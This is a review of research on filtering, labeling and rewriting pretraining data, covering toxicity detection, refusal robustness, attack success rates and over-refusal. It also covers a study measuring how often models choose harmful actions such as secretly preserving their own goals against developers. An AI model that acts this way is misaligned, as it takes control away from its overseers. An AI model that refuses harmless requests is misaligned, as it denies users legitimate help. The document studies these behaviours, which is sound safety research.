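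The nearest evidence from large models is older and doesn't come from controlled experiments. *OPT* (2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta trained partly on unmoderated Reddit discussions. Its developers prompted it to judge whether statements were racist or sexist, and compared it with GPT-3. The scores combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | OPT |
|---|---|---|
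| No examples | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| One example | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| Several examples, yes or no | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| Several examples, three possible answers | 0.672 | 0.812 |

OPT was also more likely than GPT-3 to write toxic text. Its developers suspect that the Reddit discussions explain both results. This explanation fits the pattern in the small models, but GPT-3 and OPT differed in many other ways. OPT's developers mention that OpenAI may have added safety controls to the version of GPT-3 available to them. Something seems to have gone wrong with GPT-3 in the third row, since several examples should not make a model so much worse than none. With no examples, the gap between the two models is small.

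*GLM-130B* (2022) reports a similar test on a large Chinese and English model and also credits the result partly to text from online forums. It credits the rest to the instruction data that the developers included in pretraining, but the test can't separate the two effects.

One reason to expect a smaller effect in current models is that they train on more text. Longpre and colleagues' settings imply about 185 billion training tokens per model, while Reflection kept 6.7 trillion tokens of general web text for Beam. If a filter removed nine-tenths of the toxic text from a dataset of that size, what remained would still be more than three times the toxic text in 185 billion unfiltered tokens of the same kind. This difference matters only if detection depends on the total amount of toxic text and not on its share of the data. Wang and colleagues found that detection improved as they added more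 toxic text, up to 320 million tokens in a run of 1 billion, but the amount and the share rose together, so their result fits either explanation.

Post-training could also make up for some of the loss. When Wang and colleagues trained their models to follow instructions, all of them got better at recognizing toxic text, including the one pretrained on almost none. But the models trained with the altered penalties still had the best combinations of good detection and low toxicity, so the instruction training hadn't erased the effect of the pretraining data. That training used only 150,000 examples, far fewer than the post-training of a commercial model. In Longpre and colleagues' study, the heavily filtered models still did worse at detection even after long fine-tuning on that task.

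## Does a model trained on filtered text still refuse harmful requests?

A model can learn to refuse after training on filtered text, but filtering alone doesn't make it refuse. A model trained without text about a dangerous subject answers questions about it poorly, and post-training can still teach it to decline them. The benefits of removing all kinds of harmful text are less clear, and in one experiment doing so slightly weakened refusals. This evidence comes only from filters applied to documents or smaller pieces of text.

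### Unable to help, or unable to tell

Researchers have predicted that a filtered model that has never read how to make a nerve agent can't explain it, however a user asks. They have also predicted that such a model won't recognize the request as dangerous and will try to answer. The second prediction is plausible because filtered models are worse at detecting toxicity. Both could be true of the same model, which might try to answer and get everything wrong.

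The usual tests measure either what a model knows or whether it refuses, but not both. A knowledge test scores whether answers are correct, regardless of whether the model should have declined. A refusal test measures how often the model complies with harmful requests, which is called the attack success rate. In *Beyond Safe Data*, for example, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) told the judge to count vague and partial attempts as compliance. A model that complies but lacks the relevant knowledge would therefore do badly on their test, even though its answers might be useless to a criminal.

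### Filtering out every kind of harm

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on filtered, rewritten or labeled text. They had GPT-4o-mini rate web pages for risk from 0 (safe) to 5, with reasons that ranged from financial advice to terrorism. They then trained a small classifier on such ratings, gave a larger language model the same rating instructions, and assigned each document the higher of the two scores. Using the higher score catches more harmful documents but also flags more harmless ones. They also tried a Llama model as a rater, but it often gave a 4 or 5 to text that people rated 0. For example, it misjudged an article about robotic sunglasses that opened with a joke about the end of the world.

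After pretraining, the models had nearly identical instruction training, which included examples of refusing. The researchers then trained them further on school mathematics problems, because earlier work had found that even harmless training can weaken refusals. The table shows attack success after that step and average scores on nine tests of general ability. Each row from the third onward adds to the one above it.

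| Pretraining text | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered by risk | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | 8.3% | |

(For moral education, the paper's text gives 20.0%, but two of its charts give 23.0%.)

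Filtering alone raised attack success by five points. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap is small and seems to come from comparing one filtered model with one unfiltered model. Most of the web text had also already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter, so it probably contained little abuse even before this filtering.

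The test also measures how well refusals persist after unrelated training, which is different from whether the model learned to refuse. Before training on the mathematics problems, the model trained on unfiltered text complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests, and the one with the rewritten and added text complied with 0.7%. Maini and colleagues don't report this figure for the model trained only on safe documents, so that model may also have refused nearly all of them.

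The larger improvements came from adding text. In one rewritten example, the caption of a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. For documents scored 4 or 5, a language model wrote dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, then turned such dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. A model pretrained on this material is trained on refusals before post-training, so these rows provide little evidence about the effect of filtering alone.

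The model in the last row had the lowest attack success. Its training data included unsafe text in which the researchers had inserted a warning marker at about one position in twenty. When the finished model wrote an answer, software repeatedly discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. When the researchers introduced the marker only during instruction training, attack success was about 30%.

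The average score on tests of general ability fell by just a tenth of a point, although the paper warns that training only on safe documents could leave out a lot of factual knowledge.

### Removing a dangerous subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a narrower target, biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid working with dangerous material, they tested their models on related but fairly harmless exam questions. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens.

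Their document-level filter starts with a word list drawn from about 24,000 documents on risky areas of biology. Software keeps any document with fewer than two of the listed terms, which quickly settles more than 90% of cases. A classifier can then examine the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. (The paper calls the word list a "blocklist", but it contains terms, not web addresses.)

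The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms. This cut 8.4% of the main dataset and 9.4% of a smaller dataset used in the final phase of training. Using the classifier in the final phase lowered the 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, to keep the number of training tokens the same for every model.

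A model could get 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right by always picking the longest answer, whereas random guessing gives 25%. To measure knowledge more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model scored each answer separately and couldn't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material for much longer than models that had only post-training safeguards.

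The experiment doesn't show whether the models would refuse harmful requests, because they had no instruction training. The filtered models did well on questions about dangerous subjects when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A chatbot with a search tool could find such passages itself, so a developer who filters out a subject still needs other safeguards.

### Filtering documents or single tokens

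Removing a subject by discarding whole documents would lose a lot of harmless text and still leave some of the subject in the documents that were kept. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this for medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. By their classifier's count, only 23% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu contained no medical tokens. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

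Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. With masking, the model reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it, much like the zero-penalty method that Wang and colleagues used on toxic text. With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model neither reads it nor is trained to predict it.

The goal was for the models to lose medical knowledge but keep biology, which is harder to keep than an unrelated subject such as philosophy. The experiments used models with 521 million parameters and varied the strictness of both kinds of filter, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both kinds made the models equally worse at predicting medical text, token filtering did less damage to how well they predicted biology papers. Very strict token filters still made the models worse at everything.

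The gap between the methods was much wider in models with 1.8 billion parameters. The document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The model trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. In multiple-choice tests, both kinds of filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to around chance. Neither had a noticeable effect on scores in the humanities or other sciences, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

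The models also answered health questions in their own words. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Another described a cold as a lack of heat. These answers are unhelpful, but they aren't refusals. A confident wrong answer may be acceptable when the question is about weapons, but a wrong answer about symptoms could hurt someone who believes it.

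### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

To find out whether models trained on filtered text can learn to refuse, Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to decline health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, and repeated the refusal training three times with different random seeds.

| Filter | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
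|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Token masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Few |
| Document | Only slightly above its rate for ordinary requests | Many |

Only token removal clearly beat the unfiltered model. Document filtering did badly because the model learned to refuse without learning which requests to refuse. Its poor performance partly depends on the form of the refusal. When the researchers taught the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and was only a little worse than the unfiltered model on health questions.

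Rathi and Radford suggest that removing medical text from the training data can make a model better at refusing medical questions because the model then only has to distinguish material it trained on from material it didn't. This would also explain why removal worked better than masking, which still leaves the medical words in the model's input.

They tested this explanation by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well in models trained on filtered text as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But in small token-filtered models, they were clearly worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model that had lost all of virology might therefore learn to refuse every question about viruses, but have trouble refusing only the dangerous ones.

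### Filtering knowledge and filtering style

These results seem to contradict Maini and colleagues, who found that removing unsafe text weakened refusals. The most likely reason is that the filters removed different text.

Knowledge of how to grow a particular virus is precise and appears in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't easily work it out. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with what they call propensities, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with a harmful request. Propensities don't require exact facts, so a model can pick them up from almost any text. For example, a helpful model that knows ordinary English can write a cruel message to a classmate even if its training data contained no such messages.

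The effect of filtering on a model's ability to recognize harmful text also depends on what was removed. A question about an unfamiliar pathogen stands out to the filtered model because it contains words the model has rarely or never seen. "Nobody would miss you" contains only common words, which a toxicity filter leaves in the data while removing some of the examples that would show the model when they are abusive.

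Answering a request for malware takes technical knowledge, while answering one for a racist joke takes almost none, and standard sets of harmful requests include many kinds of harm. An average attack success rate could therefore hide that a filter makes a model safer on one kind of request and less safe on another. Maini and colleagues also scored each document with a single number that combined very different risks, so their experiment can't show which removals weakened the refusals.

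This explanation is still a hypothesis. No experiment here applied a knowledge filter and a toxicity filter to the same dataset and gave the resulting models the same refusal tests. The studies also differ in model size, post-training and how they measured success.

### When harmful facts follow from harmless ones

Removing knowledge can fail if the model can infer the missing facts. Li and colleagues demonstrated this in an invented world of drugs, where they controlled every fact the model saw. They counted text saying that drug B leads to heart failure as acceptable, because patients ask about side effects, but counted text answering which drug causes heart failure as harmful, because somebody might use the answer to hurt a person.

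They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this text and taught them to refuse the harmful questions. All of the models refused when asked directly. The researchers then tried to get around the refusals, and separately gave the models more harmless training:

| Pretraining text | Harmful answers when researchers got around refusals | Harmful answers after more training |
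|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful answers rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of harmful effects removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmful answers removed, safety labels added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The model in the first row had learned from its training text that drug B leads to heart failure, and from harmless examples how to go from an effect back to its cause, so it could combine the two. Removing every mention of a harmful effect prevented this, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the permitted questions included ones about harmful side effects. The additional training also trained the models to go from effects to causes, which made it a harder test than mathematics problems would have been.

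Filtering out knowledge works best when it removes enough of the surrounding subject to keep the model from inferring what is missing. O'Brien and colleagues discarded any document with two listed terms, which also removed much harmless biology, and Rathi and Radford tried to remove nearly all of clinical medicine. Removing only explicit instructions would preserve more useful text, but a capable model might reconstruct them. Larger models are better at this, so results from a model with 135 million parameters may understate the problem.

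### Adding safety labels to the text

The labels in the last row of that table come from a method that Li and colleagues call Safety Reflection Pretraining. Their software splits each document into pieces of up to about a hundred words. A small safety model judges each piece "safe" or "unsafe", and the software inserts the verdict after the piece. If the verdict is "unsafe", the software also adds a category, such as violence, and the signal for a model to stop writing. Post-training uses the same format, so the finished chatbot regularly checks its own answer as it writes.

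The researchers also tested safety labels outside the invented world, on models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They kept the unsafe text in the training data and compared the model trained with safety labels to a standard model and to SafeLM, the published model from Maini and colleagues. All three refused nearly every direct request. When the researchers tried to get around the refusals, the model with safety labels complied least often.

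In another comparison, a model that learned to label responses as safe or unsafe only in post-training identified 80% of unsafe responses, while one that had also seen such labels throughout pretraining identified 91%. The second model's warnings were correct slightly less often (95%, compared with 98%). Both models had read the same web text, so the improvement came from the labels. For recognizing harmful text, exposure to it may therefore matter less than having it labeled as harmful when the model reads it.

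The method's protection depends partly on the provider controlling any later training and the format of the prompts, a weakness that knowledge filtering largely avoids. When the researchers removed that control, much of the protection disappeared, especially if the later training was itself harmful.

### Refusing harmless requests

The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Maini and colleagues gave their finished model 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics and found it at least as helpful as the standard model, although they mention a modest downside from over-refusal in their introduction. They didn't report this test for each step, so it doesn't show the effect of filtering alone.

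Li and colleagues judged SafeLM less favorably. It complied with 89% of 300 everyday requests, compared with 94% for their standard model and 96% for the model with safety labels. It also scored 13% on a test of following exact instructions, compared with 27% and 28% for the other two. They attribute both results to severe over-refusal, but SafeLM had different instruction training, which could also explain its low score on exact instructions. SafeLM's answers beat a set of reference answers 38% of the time, more often than either of the other models' answers did, which seems inconsistent with general over-refusal.

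*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares models that got safety data at different points in pretraining. Models that got it from the start, or after the first fifth of training, complied slightly more often with harmless requests than those that got it later. When the researchers also steered the models away from unsafe continuations, the models that got the data early refused slightly more often, but a larger share of their answers were helpful.

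None of these studies measured refusals of harmless requests that are written in African American Language or mention a particular identity. Pretraining filters could plausibly cause such refusals. If a safety classifier gives a high risk score to a harmless page about gay teenagers, an ordinary filter discards the page. In Maini and colleagues' approach, a high enough score turns it into a dialogue in which someone declines to discuss a request. With safety labels, the model learns to treat the passage as unsafe and stop. In the last two cases, the classifier's mistake could train the model to refuse. Tests made up of everyday English requests wouldn't reveal this.

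The studies also didn't test refusal after source-level filtering. Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources from the Pile, but they measured toxicity and question answering. Blocking sources would probably leave the model with a good deal of knowledge about a broad subject such as medicine. More than three-quarters of the documents that Rathi and Radford examined contained some medical text, so medical passages would remain throughout the data even if a developer blocked every medical website.

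## Does filtering make later alignment training easier or harder?

The effect depends on what the filter removes. In small models, adding text from a very toxic website made later efforts to suppress toxicity work better, so filtering out such text may make this part of alignment training harder. By contrast, when a document-level filter removed text about AI, the resulting models chose harmful actions less often, and the difference shrank but remained after post-training. Instead of deleting unwanted text, developers can label it, tell the model which website it came from, or rewrite it. Each method avoids some of the losses from deletion, but most of the evidence comes from small models.

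### Why toxic text might help

Earlier research suggests that post-training bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether a model with a clearer internal concept of toxicity would be easier to correct.

A concept in a language model often corresponds to a direction in its activations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Pushing the activations away from one concept then also disturbs others. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. If each concept has a direction v of length 1, the entanglement of concept i is

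max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j

A direction's overlap with the others is 0 if it is at right angles to all of them and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. Suppose the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.5. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity would also move them half a unit away from informal speech, so the model might become stilted as well as polite. With an overlap of 0.1, this side effect would be much smaller.

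The researchers first tested this on a tiny model with four-dimensional activations. They trained it on three artificial sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way. This gave the model 12 sequences to represent in four dimensions. Even if it spread them out perfectly, their entanglement would be

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

The team varied how much data one source supplied and trained ten models on each mixture. When the source was rare, its sequences were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell toward about 0.8, the level of the other sequences.

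By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text might entangle toxicity with more common concepts, but Li and colleagues didn't measure this in a real language model, where nobody knows how many concepts there are.

### Adding 4chan to C4

The main experiment used versions of OLMo 1B trained from scratch on C4 plus posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. The amount of C4 stayed the same while 4chan's share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. There were two models for each mixture.

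As the share of 4chan data rose, the models got better at judging whether a statement was toxic. The researchers also trained a linear probe to detect toxicity on each of OLMo 1B's 384 attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens. With 25% 4chan data, the average probe was about one percentage point more accurate than with no 4chan data (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads had unusually accurate probes. The gain is small, and an accurate probe doesn't prove low entanglement, since a direction can identify toxicity well and still overlap with other features.

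The researchers then steered the models by picking 30 attention heads and shifting their activations away from toxicity as the model generated text, at one of three strengths. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't training in the usual sense. They also tried two common kinds of post-training: fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

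The toxicity scores below come from Perspective API and run from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better in every column.

| 4chan share | Later method | Toxigen prompts | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| 0% | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 0% | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
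| 0% | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| 10% | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan wrote more toxic text than the clean model. Weak steering cut its Toxigen score by two-thirds, with hardly any increase in loss, but cut the clean model's score by only an eighth. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's.

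Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity but raised perplexity on ordinary text from about 14 to 25. On Real Toxicity Prompts, part of the advantage disappears when the two models are compared at similar loss. The clean model with strong steering scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, while the 4chan model with medium steering scored 14.3 at 2.85. The larger advantage on Toxigen may be partly because the researchers trained the probes on Toxigen statements.

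The DPO result matters more for ordinary developers, who are more likely to use this kind of training than steering. When 10% of the pretraining data came from 4chan, DPO reduced toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts to 13.0, compared with 29.7 for the clean model, with almost the same loss. With fine-tuning on example answers, including the 4chan text improved the score by only about two points. Both methods used general-purpose data, so post-training aimed at toxicity could give different results.

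Li and colleagues also used an automated attack to search for prompts that would make the models comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the one whose training data included 4chan. The test had only 200 requests, so the 7.5-point difference between the models could easily be chance.

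### What else changed along with toxicity

Adding 4chan is a source-level change, so it brings in slang, short replies and political arguments as well as insults. Any of these could help a model represent informal hostility. It also lengthens training, because the researchers added the posts to C4 instead of replacing part of it, which raised the total by 28%, from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion.

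To check whether the extra training explained the effect on general ability, they compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan to 32.1% with 10% and 32.8% with 20%, so moderate amounts of 4chan did no visible harm. They didn't run a similar check for steering or DPO, or train a model on harmless forum posts. Wang and colleagues did use harmless Reddit sentences as a control and found that only toxic ones improved their probes. This makes toxicity the more likely cause here too, although Wang and colleagues didn't test steering.

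The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a developer just stops filtering. About 4% of raw Common Crawl pages are toxic by GPT-4o's labels. That is less than half the 4chan share that worked best in this experiment, and most of those pages are probably milder than 4chan. Li and colleagues say they give a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic data. Their result is good evidence that exposure can help, but a developer who wanted the same benefit might have to add a toxic source on purpose.

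### Removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of unwanted text: discussion of AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. A chatbot is usually told that it is an AI, so if its training text mostly describes AIs as dangerous, it may behave that way.

The filter removed this text document by document, using a word list that the paper calls a blocklist. Some terms were enough to remove a document on their own, such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" and "transformer", which can mean a type of neural network or a part of the electricity grid. Other terms worked in pairs, so the filter removed a document that mentioned a robot if it also contained a word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals".

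The team wanted the filter to catch all 230 hand-labeled examples of hostile AIs and other nonhuman minds, so they accepted that it would also remove many documents it didn't need to. One discarded page was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course but included a guest's remark that humans would always be at war with another equally intelligent species. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team repeated some of the remaining documents to make up for it.

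The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, the team also added AI-written documents in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the training text. The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions each, so random guessing would give the harmful answer half the time. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own.

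The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action on questions drawn from articles about AI safety. The last three columns are for post-trained models, which received different system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message).

| Pretraining text | Base model | No system prompt | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
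| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4.2% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

Filtering alone reduced how often a base model chose the harmful action from 45% to 31%. But filtering also removed a lot of neutral text about AI, so the result doesn't show that stories about evil machines caused the harmful choices. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than filtering. Many of these documents described the situations in the test, but the improvement was just as large on questions the team had written no documents for.

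### Why the gap narrowed after post-training

All the models then had the same post-training, with over two million example conversations followed by DPO. Tice and colleagues write that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappears after this, but they are comparing only the two models that were also trained on added documents about well-behaved AI. Without a system prompt, those two chose the harmful action 15.6% and 13.2% of the time.

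For the models without added documents, the gap narrowed after post-training but did not close. It was 14 points before post-training. Afterward, it was 4 points with no system prompt and 10 points with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant." The 10-point gap is the fairest comparison with the base models, which were also told that they were AI.

The gap narrowed because the unfiltered model improved, while the filtered one stayed at about 31%. Post-training shows a model how one particular assistant behaves, which probably displaces some of what it learned about AI from the web. Telling the model it is an AI assistant may bring some of that back. In the pair with added documents, both models had already trained on millions of accounts of AI behaving well, so the rest of the web text may have made little difference. The researchers didn't test any of these explanations.

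The safety examples used in post-training were mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests, not about deception or power-seeking. Training that targeted the behaviors in the test might have closed more of the gap.

### Do the two results conflict?

Li et al. and Tice et al. both found that the model trained on more of the unwanted text behaved worse before post-training. Their results differed only afterward. In Li et al., the 4chan model became less toxic than the clean one after steering or DPO, while in Tice et al., the unfiltered model remained worse than the filtered one after post-training.

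Li and colleagues measured how toxic a model's own writing was, while Tice and colleagues measured which of two prewritten actions a model picked, a simpler task that may not predict how a model would act with real tools. The two studies also concern different kinds of text. A model can learn to recognize a 4chan insult as an example of how some people write without treating it as a guide to its own behavior, but a description of a scheming AI assistant is much closer to a description of the chatbot itself.

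One of Tice and colleagues' results resembles the 4chan finding. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining was the worst base model in the table, but after post-training it did better than both the filtered and unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the behavior easier to correct. However, when they added such documents only in the last 9% or the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained models chose the harmful action about 45% of the time. They trained one model per mixture, so the good result could be due to chance.

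### How easily later training overrides earlier text

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the influence of pretraining text on a model's behavior is easily overridden. If that influence were strong, developers would have to get the filtering right before post-training began. The experiments tested adding documents rather than filtering them, in models with up to about 110 billion parameters.

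One experiment used an invented job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. Before post-training, one model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time, so the earlier documents had determined how each model generalized from the examples.

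The researchers then repeated the experiment after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favor the opposite aim. The first model followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

The documents also had a smaller effect when later examples left out some of the rules. For two rules that appeared only in the documents, compliance rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. In a separate test with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the charter documents raised rule-following by only 8 points, compared with 34 with ordinary fine-tuning.

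These results fit those of Tice and colleagues, whose post-training barely covered the situations in their test. Pretraining text probably affects behavior most in situations where later training gives no clear guidance. A filter's effect on alignment could therefore show up only in unusual situations, not in ordinary chats.

### Labeling text instead of deleting it

Developers can also label unwanted text and keep it in the training data. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this, called conditional training. The researchers scored every sentence with Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier, and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of sentence but could use the markers to tell them apart. To get polite text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" marker.

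The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens, mostly text from the Pile. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the text they generated fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. The same classifier produced the labels and the scores, so the scores may overstate the improvement.

Korbak and colleagues also tried document-level filtering, in which they discarded documents with bad average scores and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal. This also reduced toxicity, but it made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage, a test of general ability. The labeled model did slightly better on this test than the one with ordinary training. The researchers didn't test toxicity detection, so their study can't show whether labeling preserves that ability too.

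They also tried penalizing the model for predicting toxic tokens, much like the reversed penalty that Wang and colleagues used later. The penalized model resisted hostile prompts best, but it was much worse at predicting the last word of a passage. The labeled model also resisted hostile prompts far better than the ordinary one, although its answers were still getting more toxic after ten rounds of increasingly effective attacks.

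Labels worked better when used from the start of training. In an experiment aimed at keeping models from revealing personal information, the error score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when they began halfway, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth of training. Korbak and colleagues also mention that Google got good results by labeling only a fraction of PaLM 2's data.

Results from larger models are mixed. Li and colleagues tested two similar methods on OLMo 1B, adding either a toxicity score to the training text or a sentence labeling it as toxic or non-toxic. On Toxigen prompts, toxicity fell from 41.4 for the clean model to 22.0 and 19.0 with these methods. On Real Toxicity Prompts, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. The labels also raised the loss by more than 0.1.

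*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested when to add the harmfulness tags, rewritten text and refusals from *Safety Pretraining*. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models trained only on safe documents until this material was added. With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when it was added after 20% or 60% of training. The model that saw only safe documents, which amounts to document-level filtering throughout, was the least safe. When software used the tags to reject risky continuations, adding the material from the start worked best. Adding it early also made it easier for probes to separate safe from harmful text. Average scores on seven tests of general ability were 37.2% with the material from the start and 36.1% with safe documents only, so it did no obvious harm.

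Labels keep text that a filter would discard, but they don't correct the classifier's mistakes. If Detoxify wrongly marks a friendly sentence in African American Language as bad, the model may learn to avoid such language, and safety labels carry the same risk. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

### Telling the model where a page came from

A web address can also serve as a label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the host name in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Their method, MeCo, uses source-level information but doesn't remove any source.

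A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after training on 160 billion tokens, with web addresses included until the last stage. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. Replacing each host name with a random code worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from showing which pages belong together, not from what the names mean. Removing the addresses for the last stage was essential, because a model trained with them throughout averaged only 50.3% when tested without them.

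Addresses also let users steer the finished model. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address reduced the average toxicity of the model's text several-fold, as measured by Detoxify. An address can also make the model worse. On one set of common-sense questions, 4chan's address lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 53.6%, while a trivia website's address raised it to 60.9%.

MeCo might let a developer keep a forum or blogging platform that would otherwise be on a URL blocklist. The experiments don't show how safe this would be, because the main training data had already been strictly filtered, the toxicity test had the model write freely without hostile prompts, and Gao and colleagues didn't study post-training. Like other source-level methods, MeCo also gives every discussion on a forum the same label.

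*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found another limitation by training models on artificial text generated by known rules. Models trained with metadata labels were worse than models trained without them at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, but did about as well with longer prompts. If the same is true of real text, training with addresses could make a chatbot slightly worse at answering brief questions, which give few clues about what the user wants.

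### Rewriting toxic passages

A developer can also rewrite a toxic passage to remove the toxicity and keep the rest of its meaning. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with two language models in *Detoxification for LLM*. The larger model receives a toxic passage and instructions to rewrite it politely. The smaller model was trained on hate speech, so its predictions show which words a hateful writer would probably use next.

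At each step, the software compares the two models' predictions. If δ is the difference between them, the strength of the correction is

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

When the models agree, δ and α are both 0 and the scores stay the same. When δ is 1, α is about 0.41. The software then lowers the scores of the tokens that the hateful model favors most strongly compared with the larger one. As α rises, it lowers the scores of more tokens, and by larger amounts. This leaves most of the vocabulary unchanged, whereas earlier methods of this kind often blocked so many words that the text became incoherent.

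The software produces several versions and keeps the one with the highest value of

½ × (1 − toxicity) + ½ × similarity to the original

A version with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity to the original of 0.8 would score 0.85, higher than the 0.775 for a version with a toxicity of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.95.

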